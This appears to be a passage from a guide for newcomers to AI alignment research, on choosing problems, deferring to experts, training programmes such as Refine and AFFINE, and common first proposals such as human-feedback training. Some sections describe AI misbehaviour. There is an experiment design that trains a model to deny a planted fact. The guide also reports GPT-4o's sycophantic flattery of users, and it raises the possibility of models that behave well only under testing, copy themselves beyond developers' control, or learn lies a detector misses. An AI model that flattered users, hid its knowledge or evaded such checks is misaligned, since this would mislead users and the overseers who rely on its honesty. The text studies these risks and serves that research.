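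By Hamming's standard, Alice did nothing wrong. She had no way to attack the problem, found this out in a few months, and left. A reply under *Abstract advice* similarly says that newcomers who aim at the core problems usually give up fairly quickly, because they "spin their wheels" and can more or less tell. The reply's writer came to research at MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit known for alignment theory) by doing this work alongside something else. They have suggested to about ten people that they get a job and spend five hours a week, a little more than Hamming's Friday afternoons, on alignment from first principles. The writer doesn't know whether this has worked for any of them, and suspects that people tend to adopt their employer's opinions instead.

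Evidence for Carol is harder to find. One commenter on the postmortem asked whether this happens, since the community rewards people for pointing out new difficulties. Another replied that it certainly does, and that five years earlier people had said openly that the real problems were too hard and that they needed to eat and have friends. A third had met 100 to 200 people who work mainly on AI safety and thought the vast majority were working on comfortable, tractable things.

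The first commenter agreed that some people choose problems for their tractability but was not convinced that they flinch or deceive themselves. The commenter also thought that about 90 per cent of the alignment researchers they knew were doing work that looked good in terms of the big problem. The replies about comfortable work don't settle this, because a researcher who has flinched and one who has sensibly chosen a tractable problem look alike from outside. Wentworth concedes that he is speculating about what other people are thinking and that this is unfair to them. His closest thing to experimental evidence is a workshop where people had to solve levels of the puzzle game Baba Is You at the first attempt. Participants apparently kept introducing a simplifying assumption and insisting that the level was impossible without it, which is evidence for only one kind of rationalisation, and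 only in a puzzle game.

One later reviewer of the postmortem thought that much of what Wentworth condemns is researchers rightly prioritising tractable problems, and said he was wrong about checkable facts such as the technical background of MATS participants. Another found the account of flinching insightful but believed that people with well-developed curiosity and taste can do great alignment work without trying to solve the whole problem.

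### Which happens more often?

Wentworth is sure that avoidance is more common. In his 2022 principles, he calls it by far the most common failure among people who consider themselves alignment researchers, and by 2024 he saw flinching in the large majority of people he talked to. Benson-Tilsen seems to agree, writing that most people don't do real alignment research. Hamming also thought that the average scientist does safe, routine work almost all the time. Nanda calls the endless search for the best option a common trap, but he doesn't compare it with avoidance, and he doesn't object to beginners choosing easy problems.

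These impressions probably undercount the people who never begin. Suppose that each year 40 newcomers get stuck and leave after three months, while another 40 switch to an easier problem and stay for three years. At any moment, about 10 people in the field will be stuck and 120 will have switched. An experienced researcher who talks to all of them would conclude that switching is twelve times as common, although the two happen equally often. People who leave after three months are also less likely to write about their experience. These numbers are made up, and in reality either outcome could be more common.

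The two groups need different advice. Telling Carol to face the hard problem might help her notice what she has done, but the same advice would probably make matters worse for Nanda's reader, who already can't choose.

### A month without pressure for results

The organisers of AFFINE, an alignment theory seminar first held in 2026, blame the pressure to produce something. Funders and employers reward work they can easily understand, and most training programmes last only a few months. In a field without settled methods, the organisers argue, the only way to be sure of producing something in that time is to accept someone else's framing early and work on a reachable problem within it. They also expect AI to become better at solving well-specified problems than at finding the right question, which would make the slower work of finding questions more valuable for people to learn.

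Thirty participants, most with a background in science or mathematics, lived together for a month. The organisers told them that nobody would judge them on their output or on how many concepts they learned, but the participants didn't believe it. By the organisers' account, they tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted and do that instead, since people are normally judged on output. In the end, it helped to tell them plainly that they were there to work on ambitious theory, and not on anything empirical or anything they could make significant headway on in a month.

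This suggests to mentors that permission to be unproductive isn't enough. A newcomer who hears "don't worry about results" may still worry, and may now also have to guess what counts as doing well. The organisers believe they eventually got participants to think freely, and point to the number of whiteboards people filled, but they say they can't measure it.

A month after the seminar, participants rated how strongly they would recommend it at 9.1 out of 10 on average, and its effect on their understanding of the alignment problem at 8.6. The organisers themselves write that these numbers don't matter. The ratings measure satisfaction and a feeling of having learned something. They don't show whether anybody managed to start on a hard problem, and a month would be too early to tell.

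Wentworth would expect a seminar like this to help only some people. He thinks that making any progress on the core problems takes roughly the technical ability of a physicist a few years past a doctorate, and that the typical science undergraduates who enter through student clubs don't have it. He has tried training people and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. If he is right, removing deadlines would give newcomers less to worry about but leave most of them as stuck as before. If the AFFINE organisers are right, some of the people he considers incapable were reacting to incentives rather than lacking ability. Testing this would require following the participants for a few years and comparing them with similar people who didn't attend.

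### Turning a hard question into a first experiment

A newcomer who doesn't know how to start on a hard problem can sometimes find a way in by changing the problem and keeping track of what the change removes. For example, the problem of eliciting latent knowledge is how to learn what a model knows when we cannot check its answers. The obvious obstacle is that any method will produce answers, but nobody can tell whether they are right.

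One way round this is to plant a belief in a model, so that the experimenter knows what the model ought to know. In 2025 Nanda encouraged newcomers to work with models of this kind, because it is hard to test a lie detector without them. A small version could go like this:

1. Invent a fact, for example that the only bridge in a made-up town closed in 2019. Get a language model to write a few hundred news items, council minutes and travel tips that take the closure for granted, and train a small open model on them.
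2. Ask the trained model to plan a lorry's route through the town. If it sends the lorry over the bridge, it hasn't absorbed the fact in a way that affects its behaviour, and there is no point in continuing until it does.
3. Train the model to answer that the bridge is open whenever someone asks directly. Then check that it still routes the lorry another way.
4. Train a probe to tell true statements from false ones using ordinary facts, such as the capitals of countries. Apply it to the model's internal activity while the model reads "the bridge is closed", and see whether the probe classifies the statement as true.

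The first two steps might take a day or two, and they can be enough to rule out the project. A complete test needs more than the one fact about the bridge, because a probe guessing at random will get a single fact right half the time. With twenty unrelated planted facts, half written as true statements and half as false ones, guessing would get fifteen or more right only about 2% of the time.

The experiment also needs to control for a simpler explanation, that the probe responds to familiar wording. The experimenter can train a second copy of the model on documents that mention the closure just as often but describe it as a false rumour. If the probe also classifies the statement as true in that copy, it is probably detecting that the words appeared in training.

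In the smaller problem, as in the original, the model's direct answer is wrong, so the method has to get the truth some other way. The smaller problem lacks most of the original's other important features.

| In the original question | In the planted-belief experiment |
|---|---|
| The model's own answer may be false | Kept: the model denies the closure |
| Nobody has the correct answers | Lost: the experimenter wrote them |
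| Sensors can fool the people who supply the training labels | Lost: the labels concern well-known facts |
| The model acquired its knowledge in ordinary training | Lost: the experimenter's documents supplied it |
| Some of the knowledge may be hard to put into human terms | Lost: each fact fits in a sentence |
| A capable model might try to hide what it knows | Mostly lost: the model only learned to deny particular facts |

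Carol avoided the difficulty that sensors add, and a second experiment can restore part of it. In this experiment, each of many invented towns has a camera that watches its bridge. In some towns, according to the planted documents, vandals have replaced the live feed with old footage, so a closed bridge looks open. A researcher trains the probe only on towns where the cameras work, using labels from people who see only the footage. In those towns, "the bridge is open" and "the bridge looks open on camera" are either both true or both false, so the labels don't determine which of the two the probe learns to track.

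The experimenter can then test the probe on the towns with tampered cameras. If it classifies those bridges as closed, it has picked up the information in the model. If it classifies them as open, it has learned to predict what a person watching the footage would think. Either result bears on the original question, though one success would be weak evidence about a far more capable model in which nobody planted the information.

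Carol could have run the first experiment too. *Focus on the Hardest Part First* distinguishes working on A to make progress on C from working on A to avoid C, and which one she is doing depends on what she does next. If she writes down the missing sensors before she starts and then tries to restore them, she is using the easy problem to make progress on the hard one. If she plants a third and fourth batch of facts because the probe works so well on them, she has probably switched problems.

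A sceptic in the discussion of the postmortem would still question her claim that her work is a useful part of some larger solution. The sceptic argues that making a part that fits is itself a difficult design problem unless she knows what the rest of the solution looks like. She can avoid that argument by claiming less. A probe that finds planted facts behind a trained denial is a reasonable result for a first project, and she can report it without suggesting that it would work when the camera is wrong.

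## What goes wrong when newcomers are told to think for themselves?

Newcomers who ask which alignment problem matters most soon find that experienced researchers give incompatible answers. The usual advice is then to form an inside view. Some put off research until they have settled questions that the experts haven't. Others start at once on an idea that somebody worked through years ago.

### Inside views and the reasons for having one

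Most beliefs about AI are part inside view and part deference. (Forecasters use "inside view" differently, for a judgement based on the details of a case rather than on how often similar things have happened.) Nanda first thought AGI was scary because intelligence is important and smart people were worried. Later he could describe a specific danger, in which training produces a network with its own goals, which give it a reason to seek power. He still took a lot on trust, including that AGI would come and that it would come from deep learning. Buck (2020), in *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models*, recommends keeping a map of the steps in an argument that one hasn't worked through or is taking on faith. A newcomer could make this map in an afternoon, and would probably find that they defer on most of it.

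Nanda gives four reasons for forming inside views. One is accuracy, since people who defer may trust the wrong expert. He is mostly unconvinced by this one, because he can easily find people smarter than him who have thought about a question for longer, and he can average their opinions.

Another reason is that a group needs independent checks. Suppose a researcher has evidence that favours some direction by three to one, so someone who started at even odds should now be 75% confident. Two colleagues adopt the researcher's view on trust. A newcomer who talks to all three and counts them as separate pieces of evidence multiplies the odds to 27 to one and becomes 96% confident, though the evidence still supports only 75%. Nanda takes this concern seriously but wouldn't spend more than 5% of his effort on it. One commenter thought he was underrating it, arguing that the case for working on AGI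 safety had been underdeveloped two years earlier and had improved because many more people published their own views.

The reason Nanda cares about most is motivation, since it is hard to work on something you don't believe in, though he adds that people differ in this. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *Dangers of deference* (2022) lists a related harm. People who are going to defer anyway have little use for new information, so they stop looking for it.

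The last reason for newcomers to think for themselves is that it improves their research. Researchers make many small decisions every day, and they make better ones when they understand the work and why it matters. *Dangers of deference* points out that people who borrow an opinion don't get the details that produced it. They therefore can't use it to guide their next decision or update it correctly when new evidence arrives. In Shah's example, Bob's robustness project went wrong in this way.

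The advice to "think for yourself" doesn't specify how much independence newcomers need or when they should defer to others. Both depend on why they want to form their own views. A person who mainly wants accurate opinions may do best by averaging experts' views, while a person who wants to run good experiments needs to understand one area in detail and can defer about the rest. Nanda tries to form his own views but keeps them separate from what he believes after taking other people's opinions into account, and he relies on the second when he makes big decisions.

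### Having to settle everything first

Nanda nearly gave up on the field because he thought he had to settle which research mattered before he graduated. He describes himself as anxious and bad at dealing with uncertainty, and he had come to feel that it was low-status to work on something because smart people endorsed it. But the smart people contradicted each other, so most of them had to be wrong, and he was expecting himself to succeed within months where most of them had apparently failed. He also had an offer in quantitative finance, which would have been an easier life and one he already knew he would enjoy.

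Nanda got out of this by starting work. He took a year off after graduating and did three research internships, on theory at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, on fairness and bias at DeepMind, and on interpretability at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. It helped to realise that he could go back to finance in a year or two, and to hear from a researcher at OpenAI who had begun without clear views and formed them gradually by spending time in a research environment. He then joined Anthropic without being sure it was the best option. A few months later he was happy with the choice, though he still had big gaps in his understanding of how interpretability would reduce the danger.

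Looking back, he compares the task to a PhD, which takes several years and gives someone an inside view of one narrow area. He thinks whether AGI threatens humanity is a harder question than most thesis topics, so nobody should expect to answer it before their first job. He suggests spending perhaps 10% of one's time on such questions in the long run, and more when a career decision is close. He also says engineers, research assistants and operations staff can do great work while deferring.

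A student organiser who replied to him had felt the same pressure. They felt like an impostor for lacking inside views, and had three months before graduation to decide whether to move into AI safety research. They put some of this down to their own anxiety. They had also started giving the same upsetting advice to their group, telling members how important it was to develop inside views.

Ada, a data scientist in Finland with five years' experience in machine learning, did much of what Nanda recommends and ended up without a view. In *How I failed to form views on AI safety* (2022), she describes making excuses at first, telling people that she didn't know enough, then that she wasn't talented enough to work on the problem anyway, and then that other dangers such as pandemics were more likely. Eventually she noticed that she found a catastrophe plausible only if she knew nothing about the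 field it would come from.

In 2021 she decided to read until she understood why others were worried about AI. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made her take the danger less seriously, partly because it discusses borrowing values from AIs that aliens in other universes might have built. Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* persuaded her that people could at least study the problem sensibly. She then took the introductory course AGI Safety Fundamentals. When she asked friends who were convinced of the danger what they had read before they were convinced, the most common answer was that they had always thought the subject important. Through the course she found three people who had worked in machine learning before they got interested in safety, and all three named *Superintelligence*.

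On the course she noticed that she was taking part as "me but AI safety compatible", a version of herself who knew the jargon and talked about problems that "we" should solve. She kept her real doubts out of the discussion, so nothing she heard there could change them. She was also afraid of the answer, because either AI was a serious danger and nearly everyone who had taught her about it was wrong, or the effective altruism movement, for which she volunteered every week, had made an enormous mistake and she might have to leave it. She asked her friends whether they would still want her around if she gave up on the question. They said yes, and she concluded that the pressure to have a coherent opinion came mostly from herself.

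Telling Ada to think for herself would have added nothing, since she had been trying to for years. She thought it would help to talk with someone who would explain their own beliefs instead of sending links, and listen to her messy beliefs.

Ada's account also shows how easily a group can lose track of who has thought about what. While she was undecided, an acquaintance told her they had become less worried because Ada, who knew about AI, didn't seem to think the danger important. The acquaintance was deferring to a view that Ada didn't have. But she was still able to act as an independent check on the group without reaching a conclusion. She objected that the course described a model as "deceiving" its developers when, as she saw it, the people judging its behaviour had simply made mistakes, and the course's designer rewrote the passage. This is one person's story, and she was still deciding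 whether to care about AI risk at all, not yet choosing a research direction.

People can also get stuck by deferring. *why should i have opinions about ai timelines* (2026) starts from the view that the well-known forecasters are smarter and better informed, so there is no point in competing with them and the next step is to choose one to believe. But the forecasters themselves have surely considered any reason for preferring one of them to another, and for longer. The half-joking proposal is to assign each face of a die to a different forecaster and plan a career around the result.

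The author later decided that all this reasoning about whom to trust, though it had felt rigorous and humble, had been a way to avoid forming a view. The solution was to learn about AI. In the same post, the author also rejects reasoning purely from first principles, because it often fails worse than deference. Nobody is recommending a literally independent view of when AGI will arrive, which would require someone to ignore every existing forecast, learn machine learning from scratch and build their own model of computing trends.

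### Picking one researcher out of ten

Choosing a research agenda at random may be more reasonable than it sounds. In Nanda's example, where only one of ten researchers is right, a newcomer does better by adopting one agenda at random than by spreading belief evenly over all ten.

Picking one agenda is better than splitting time among ten only if concentrated effort achieves more than the same effort in small pieces. Suppose a newcomer has a year, one of the ten agendas is right, and progress is proportional to time spent. Splitting the year equally guarantees a tenth of a year on the right agenda. Picking one gives a 10% chance of spending the whole year on it, which also averages a tenth of a year.

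The table shows expected progress under four assumptions. One unit is the progress a newcomer would make in a year on the right agenda if they spent no time learning the background.

| How progress depends on time | Split the year ten ways | Pick one at random |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to time | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Proportional to the square of time | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Proportional to the square root of time | 0.32 | 0.10 |
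| Three months of learning, then proportional to time | 0 | 0.075 |

Most research agendas probably resemble the second or fourth row. A newcomer needs weeks or months to learn the methods and absorb a mentor's way of thinking, so someone who spent five weeks on each of ten agendas would spend all of that time getting started. The third row might describe someone looking for flaws in other people's plans. That person should look at all ten, because they are likely to find the most obvious flaws in each plan within the first few days.

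Newcomers can also use the fourth row to estimate how long to spend comparing agendas before picking one. Someone who picks immediately has 39 productive weeks left in the year and a 10% chance of having chosen well, or 3.9 useful weeks on average. Ten weeks of comparing leaves 29 productive weeks, so it breaks even if it raises the chance of choosing well to about 13.5%. Six months of comparing leaves only 13 productive weeks, so the chance has to rise to 30%.

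Over five years, six months of comparing agendas would only have to raise the chance from 10% to just over 11% to be worthwhile. So the lost time isn't a strong argument against careful thought by someone who expects a long career. A better argument is that people can compare agendas while working on one, and may learn more that way. Nanda did this during his internships by asking the researchers he met how their work would actually matter.

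It also matters how other newcomers choose. If only one of ten agendas is right and ten newcomers each pick at random, there is about a 35% chance that nobody picks the right one. If they all follow the most famous researcher, and that researcher is no more likely than others to be right, the chance rises to 90%, even though the average number of people on the right agenda is still one. Nanda suggests choosing by personal fit, which would spread people out if their skills and interests differ.

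### Repeating what others have done

Some newcomers take thinking for themselves to mean ignoring what others have written. In 2025 Nanda called repeating existing work a common mistake in interpretability, though he gave no figures. He said people had less of an excuse now that language models can search the literature for them. In conceptual work, newcomers tend to arrive at the same few proposals for solving alignment, which the next section examines.

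A newcomer can also read the literature, think of an extension that really is new, and still be too late. Nanda describes lines of work that become popular for a year or so, make some progress, reach their limits and lose most of their researchers. The papers stay online, and someone catching up may not realise that the authors have moved on. As of September 2025 he gave three examples:

- Some researchers took apart small models trained on artificial tasks such as modular addition. Nanda did well-known work of this kind. He now thinks it has established that people can sometimes understand such models, and he doubts that more detailed findings would carry over to real ones.
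- Others looked for circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a particular task, by changing one part at a time and watching the effect. Enough papers have done this that a new one has to use the circuit to discover something further. The techniques are still worth learning.
- Many papers made small improvements to sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into pieces that people can interpret more easily. Nanda, who worked on some of these papers, thought this fashion was ending, and accepted that others might disagree. He still recommends the tools for investigating something else.

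A newcomer who drops a topic because Nanda lists it is deferring to Nanda. That seems reasonable as a first filter, since a newcomer can rarely tell from a paper that its authors have lost interest, and asking someone in the field takes five minutes. But the reason people stopped also matters. With circuits, Nanda says the parts researchers identified often had no clear meaning, and the tools for looking deeper didn't exist. Newer methods break a model's computation into more meaningful parts, and he encourages people to use them on the same kind of question. He also presents the whole list as nudges, says he may be wrong about any given direction, and tells beginners not to worry about fashion during practice projects of a few days.

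Other newcomers try to be original by questioning assumptions. Benson-Tilsen wants them to, but *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* uses the term "Outside the Box" Box for the habit of asking the easiest such question ("alignment to what?") instead of listening. Benson-Tilsen still considers that question important and unanswered.

For example, suppose a researcher explains that a model may learn a goal that earned high scores in training but isn't the one its developers intended. A newcomer interrupts to ask whose intentions should count. This is a serious question, but the model could learn the wrong goal whatever the answer. The newcomer might instead ask why training should produce a goal at all, rather than just a large collection of habits. That question would challenge the researcher's explanation, but it is hard to ask without having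 followed it.

Benson-Tilsen has also seen the reverse many times while mentoring newcomers in MATS and several other programmes. Benson-Tilsen's *Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025) describes people going around workshops asking established experts what is important and what they should work on. They were adopting a consensus, and Benson-Tilsen never found a way to make them see it. Their mentor cared a great deal about independent thought, so hearing the message evidently isn't enough. The post recommends that people who defer say so and name the person they are trusting. Benson-Tilsen considers this respectable and disapproves only of those who defer while pretending they haven't.

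### Ideas first, or reading first?

Several advisers tell newcomers not to read more before having ideas, even though doing so is the obvious way to avoid repeating earlier work. Akash and Larsen want people to write down naive hypotheses early. *Abstract advice* suggests reading Eliezer Yudkowsky's less mathematical writing on alignment and then not much more. Adam Shimi makes a similar point in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), which introduces a training programme at the London alignment company. Shimi calls it misguided to require conceptual researchers to know all the previous literature, because the field is broader than it is deep and a few key ideas matter more.

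*11 ways to be less deferential* (2026) gives some reasons for speaking up while ignorant. Stating a guess and letting others correct it is often quicker than reading everything on the subject, and someone who hasn't heard the standard view has to come up with their own. The post applies this mainly to broad questions, such as whether people should be stopping AI development, which people can discuss without much technical knowledge. Its author admits to hearing very few people worry that others defer too little, and finds it a bit troubling that those few include people who know cranks.

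Much of the conflict between thinking for yourself and reading earlier work disappears if newcomers separate having an idea from spending months on it. Suppose someone has five ideas, and half of all such ideas have been tried before. Writing the five down takes an afternoon, but testing one takes 60 days. A day spent searching for earlier work on the favourite would show whether it has been tried and save 30 days on average, so the search is clearly worth doing. Reading the whole field before writing anything down, however, might take months, and much of that reading would be irrelevant to the five ideas. It makes sense to write the ideas down first, then search for earlier work on the best one before starting the project. The search is also likely to go better because the person knows what they are looking for.

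This order works less well when nobody is available to correct the guesses. Conjecture described this as normal for people starting alone in 2022, because the main research forum gave little feedback even to established researchers and newcomers usually didn't know anyone to ask. Good supervision was still scarce in late 2025, when MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. A language model can do some of the correcting, but it will probably be better at finding a published paper than at discovering that three people tried an idea, gave up and never wrote about it.

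How much to defer also depends on the subject. Nanda is more willing to disagree with moral philosophers than with mathematicians, because mathematicians find out when a proof fails. By the same reasoning, a newcomer should read the existing experiments before claiming that a method works, but can be bolder about what the alignment problem is, because even experts get little feedback on that question. One commenter on *Dangers of deference* suggests that people who want to make new discoveries should defer mainly about what is worth investigating. When someone they trust is confident of something surprising, they would note it as something to look into, then judge it for themselves.

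### Refine, a programme that asked for originality

In 2022 Shimi ran an experimental programme called Refine, intended to produce conceptual researchers with their own radically different agendas. Shimi had in mind people such as John Wentworth, Paul Christiano and Vanessa Kosoy, each known for a distinctive approach. Shimi thought none of the existing approaches looked like a full solution. Programmes such as MATS trained newcomers under mentors who already had an approach, so the newcomers learned to see the problem as their mentor did and then found it hard to explore anything very different.

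Refine therefore had no specialist mentors. Shimi acted as a generalist who looked for the value and the flaws in almost any approach. The selection criteria, in order of priority, were being "relentlessly resourceful" (the investor Paul Graham's phrase for good startup founders), having access to unusual ideas, and understanding the alignment problem. Five people took part from August to October 2022, first in France and then in London. They received a stipend, travel and housing. Four came from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. Two already had deep contact with the field, two had thought a lot about alignment on their own, and one was fairly new to it.

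Before starting, participants read five posts with different takes on alignment. The first two weeks covered the history and philosophy of science and how people can know anything about alignment. Over the next ten weeks, each participant developed an idea, discussed its assumptions and failings with Shimi, and then either pursued the questions this raised or wrote the idea up and began another. Five established researchers, including Wentworth and Kosoy, agreed to judge the work of at least some participants.

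Shimi reported the results that November in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*. Of the five participants, two were pursuing their own research ideas, neither radically different from established approaches. One was still working on an idea, one had found a neglected opportunity in field-building (bringing people into alignment and supporting them), and one felt a need to learn more before working on alignment directly. Shimi scored this as zero out of five against the original aim and planned no further cohorts.

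Shimi blamed the way the programme had pursued its aim. It had advertised on websites and chat groups for rationalists and effective altruists, so the applicants were alike in many ways and were unlikely to include a linguist or a sociologist. The selection process hadn't put enough weight on four traits: wanting to do conceptual work immediately, coping with the strain of independent research, generating ideas, and learning from mistakes. Most participants did well on these overall, but each had at least one to improve. The programme also spent too much time discussing two of Shimi's own frameworks and giving feedback on ideas. Shimi would have preferred more explicit exercises, an early effort to find flaws in models of alignment, and a broad survey of existing work.

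The tour is a surprising item because Refine was partly a reaction against learning other people's approaches. Shimi evidently came to think that people need to know some existing work, if not all of it, to depart from it quickly.

By the end of Refine, Shimi also doubted its aim of training people to invent new agendas. Such training leaves people to work out for themselves what solving alignment requires, and Shimi now preferred to work on that question directly. Refine also seemed less necessary than when Shimi planned it, because other programmes had begun to support conceptual research.

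A commenter who later discussed Refine with Shimi considered it more of a success. The commenter thought it was harsh to judge the programme only by whether it produced new directions, because even organisers who did everything right should expect very few of those, and the most common kind of success would be variations on current approaches. They also agreed with others that three months was clearly too short.

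Some of this leniency is justified because the cohort was so small. If a programme like Refine turned one participant in ten into the founder of a radically new agenda, which would be a remarkable rate, a cohort of five would still produce none 59% of the time. At one in five, it would produce none 33% of the time. Refine asked for originality from people selected for it and paid to attempt it, and didn't get it in three months. That isn't enough to conclude that the approach never works, and there is nothing to compare the result with. When a reader asked for similar statistics from MATS and other programmes, Shimi didn't know of any.

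Participants may still have learned a lot despite the score. Several alignment researchers told Shimi that participants understood the problem deeply by the end, though some participants had already worked in the field and other researchers gave negative feedback. Participants published around 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical alignment research. All five said they would highly recommend the programme and had got more from it than from what they would otherwise have done. This is only their own estimate, but it suggests that the three months were not wasted.

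Demand for original researchers may grow. The organisations MATS Research interviewed mostly wanted people who could quickly run experiments within existing agendas. But most of the technical organisations expected people who create new agendas to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the execution. Employers may therefore soon expect newcomers to have research taste, which interviewees described as perhaps the hardest skill to develop and which programmes know least about teaching.

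AFFINE, the theory seminar held in 2026, tried another way of training independent thinkers. Its organisers also doubted that working under a single mentor encourages initiative, but they had about twenty mentors give talks and advice, including Linda Linsefors, one of Refine's five participants. The participants did most of the teaching themselves, using an app to list the topics they could explain to each other. According to *affine a retrospective*, the organisers want even more free time at the next seminar and a curriculum that begins with the hard problems and the obvious shortcomings of existing models, much the same change that Shimi had arrived at four years earlier.

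## Which alignment proposals do newcomers keep rediscovering, and where do they fail?

Newcomers who write down their ideas before reading much, as several advisers recommend, often write down the same ones. Wentworth complained in September 2022 that most people who come to alignment start with one of a few bad ideas. Which one they start with, he thought, depends largely on their background:

- People from machine learning usually propose training an AI to help align AI, for instance by having it point out problems in another AI's plans. Wentworth guessed that about 75% of them suggest some version of this first. The next section is about that idea.
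- People who don't know the standard arguments about alignment tend to propose training an AI on human feedback, or fixing problems one after another until they stop.
- People who lean towards theory, or who have a background in older kinds of AI, tend to reinvent methods for working out what humans value from how they behave. Wentworth's own first idea, in notes from around 2016, was one of these.

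He added that newcomers used to start from even worse ideas, but didn't name them. Plausible candidates are giving the AI fixed rules, sealing it off from the world and keeping an off switch.

Wentworth called all this highly subjective and tentative. The 75% is a guess, and he doesn't say how many people's first ideas he had heard, though he had spent that summer training about a dozen people in MATS.

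The list was part of an argument about funding. Some people thought funders should back nearly everyone who wants to try alignment research, much as venture capitalists back many start-ups and expect a few to succeed. This works if the bets fail independently, but a hundred newcomers with the same three ideas are closer to three bets than to a hundred. One commenter objected that a flawed first idea is no reason to refuse someone money, since people improve faster when they can work full time. Wentworth didn't really disagree, but he wanted funding to aim at getting newcomers past their first ideas rather than leaving this to chance. Another commenter said promising people could already get a few months' funding to learn, but funders would turn down anyone who insisted on one of the listed ideas without a very good argument for it.

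AI companies train models on human feedback and fix problems as they turn up, and today's chatbots would be much less useful if they didn't. So it's a little misleading to call these ideas bad. The objections are mostly to relying on them for systems whose work people can't check.

### Training on human feedback

In the usual version of this proposal, people compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The idea is attractive because nobody has to define a good answer, as long as people can recognise one.

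People can only reward answers that look good to them. A wrong answer scores as well as a right one if nobody notices the mistake, and better if people like it more. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge gives an extreme case, in which an AI guards a diamond that people watch through a camera. They would reward the AI for a convincing picture even if the diamond were gone.

A milder case reached ChatGPT's users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among other changes, the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (inappropriate agreement or flattery), and that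 the user ratings probably made this worse.

Before the launch, the few users who tried the model seemed to like it, and OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' response and later said this was the wrong decision. The episode fits the objection well, but several things changed at once, so it doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

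In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when RLHF makes a model agree more often with false beliefs. They treat training as a reweighting of the answers the model would already give, which multiplies the probability of an answer with reward r by a factor proportional to e^(βr), where β measures how strongly training favours high rewards. Agreement with a false belief becomes more common when the average of e^(βr) is higher for answers that agree than for answers that correct the user. When β is small, comparing the average rewards is enough.

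Defenders of human feedback can reply that people don't favour agreement by much. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI judge to grade how much answers in three large collections of human comparisons agreed with the user. In HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers picked the more helpful answer, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on chatbots' answers, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, whose raters came from five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three. The gap was often largest where the user was right and the model ought to agree.

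The results of the two papers together suggest that a small lean in the data can still have a large effect. Excluding ties, the HH-RLHF raters chose the more agreeable answer 1.43 times as often as the less agreeable one. A reward model that learned only this lean would score agreeable answers about 0.35 higher (the natural logarithm of that ratio). Suppose it gave the same bonus when the user was wrong, and that the chatbot endorsed a certain false belief 20% of the time before training.

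- With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of endorsing the belief by 1.43, and the rate rises to 26%.
- With β = 5, training multiplies the odds by 5.9, and the rate rises to 60%.

Even with the stronger push, a chatbot that endorsed the belief only 0.1% of the time would rise to about 0.6%, so a model that already knows the answer well is fairly safe. The calculation leaves out everything else that raters reward, including accuracy, which would make the chatbot less likely to endorse the belief. It also assumes the bonus carries over to false beliefs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues consider this possible, because a model trained on many cases where users were right might learn a general link between agreement and reward.

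The three collections differ most in some of the cases that matter here, such as when users make invalid claims about moral or personal matters. In those cases, Chatbot Arena's voters preferred the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly preferred the less agreeable one. ChatGPT's thumbs-up data is probably closer to Chatbot Arena's, because in both, users judge replies to their own messages.

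Developers can therefore reduce flattery by choosing raters and instructions more carefully and checking how raters score replies to users who are wrong. Shapira and colleagues also derive a penalty on agreement that keeps training from increasing sycophancy and otherwise changes the result as little as possible. Some flattery has other causes, though. Bhattacharjee and colleagues just put a matching user profile before the question, and the rate of inappropriate agreement rose by about seven percentage points across 14 models.

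As of 2026, human feedback works fairly well for ordinary questions, and its tendency to encourage flattery has known fixes. None of these fixes helps when raters don't know enough to tell that an answer is wrong. That problem is unsolved, and newcomers who propose human feedback without mentioning it have not yet addressed the hard part.

### Fixing problems as they appear

The GPT-4o update also makes a good case for the next idea on the list, which is to fix faults as they appear. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and that night OpenAI changed the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day. This will be familiar to software engineers, who rarely foresee every fault and don't have to if they can repair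 each one soon after it appears.

This works for failures that people can see and recover from. The flattery was easy to reverse, but OpenAI's tests and trial users missed it, and it became clear only after the full release. A model that behaves well only while people are testing it would be much harder to catch. If a model copied itself to computers that its developers don't control, they might notice immediately and still be unable to do anything.

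Repeated fixing can also make a system look safer than it is. Suppose a model has 90 faults that testers can see and 10 that they can't, and each round of repairs removes half of the visible ones. After five rounds, about three visible faults are left, so the testers report a 97% improvement. All ten hidden faults remain and now make up more than three-quarters of the total.

Some fixes may only hide the fault. If a lie detector flags a model's lies and developers train the model until the detector stops going off, they may get an honest model or one whose lies the detector misses.

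The best defence of iteration is that the alternatives are worse. One commenter under Wentworth's post thought it nearly impossible to reason correctly about such questions without experiments, and hard even with many. On this view, small failures in today's systems are the best available guide to larger failures in later ones. The commenter was replying to Wentworth's argument that people often have plenty of evidence from similar situations, even without a formal experiment. For example, nobody needs to deploy a dangerous AI to learn that people who are paid for passing inspections sometimes focus on passing them instead of improving the product.

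Both sides can accept that iteration should continue. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launches, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when other measurements look good, and in some cases to try models first on volunteers. It also said that its tests won't catch everything and that real-world use helps it find subtler problems. This is a sensible way to handle failures like flattery, but a newcomer who wants to make iteration the whole plan has to explain how it would deal with a failure that nobody notices or that happens only once.

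### Inferring what people value from what they do

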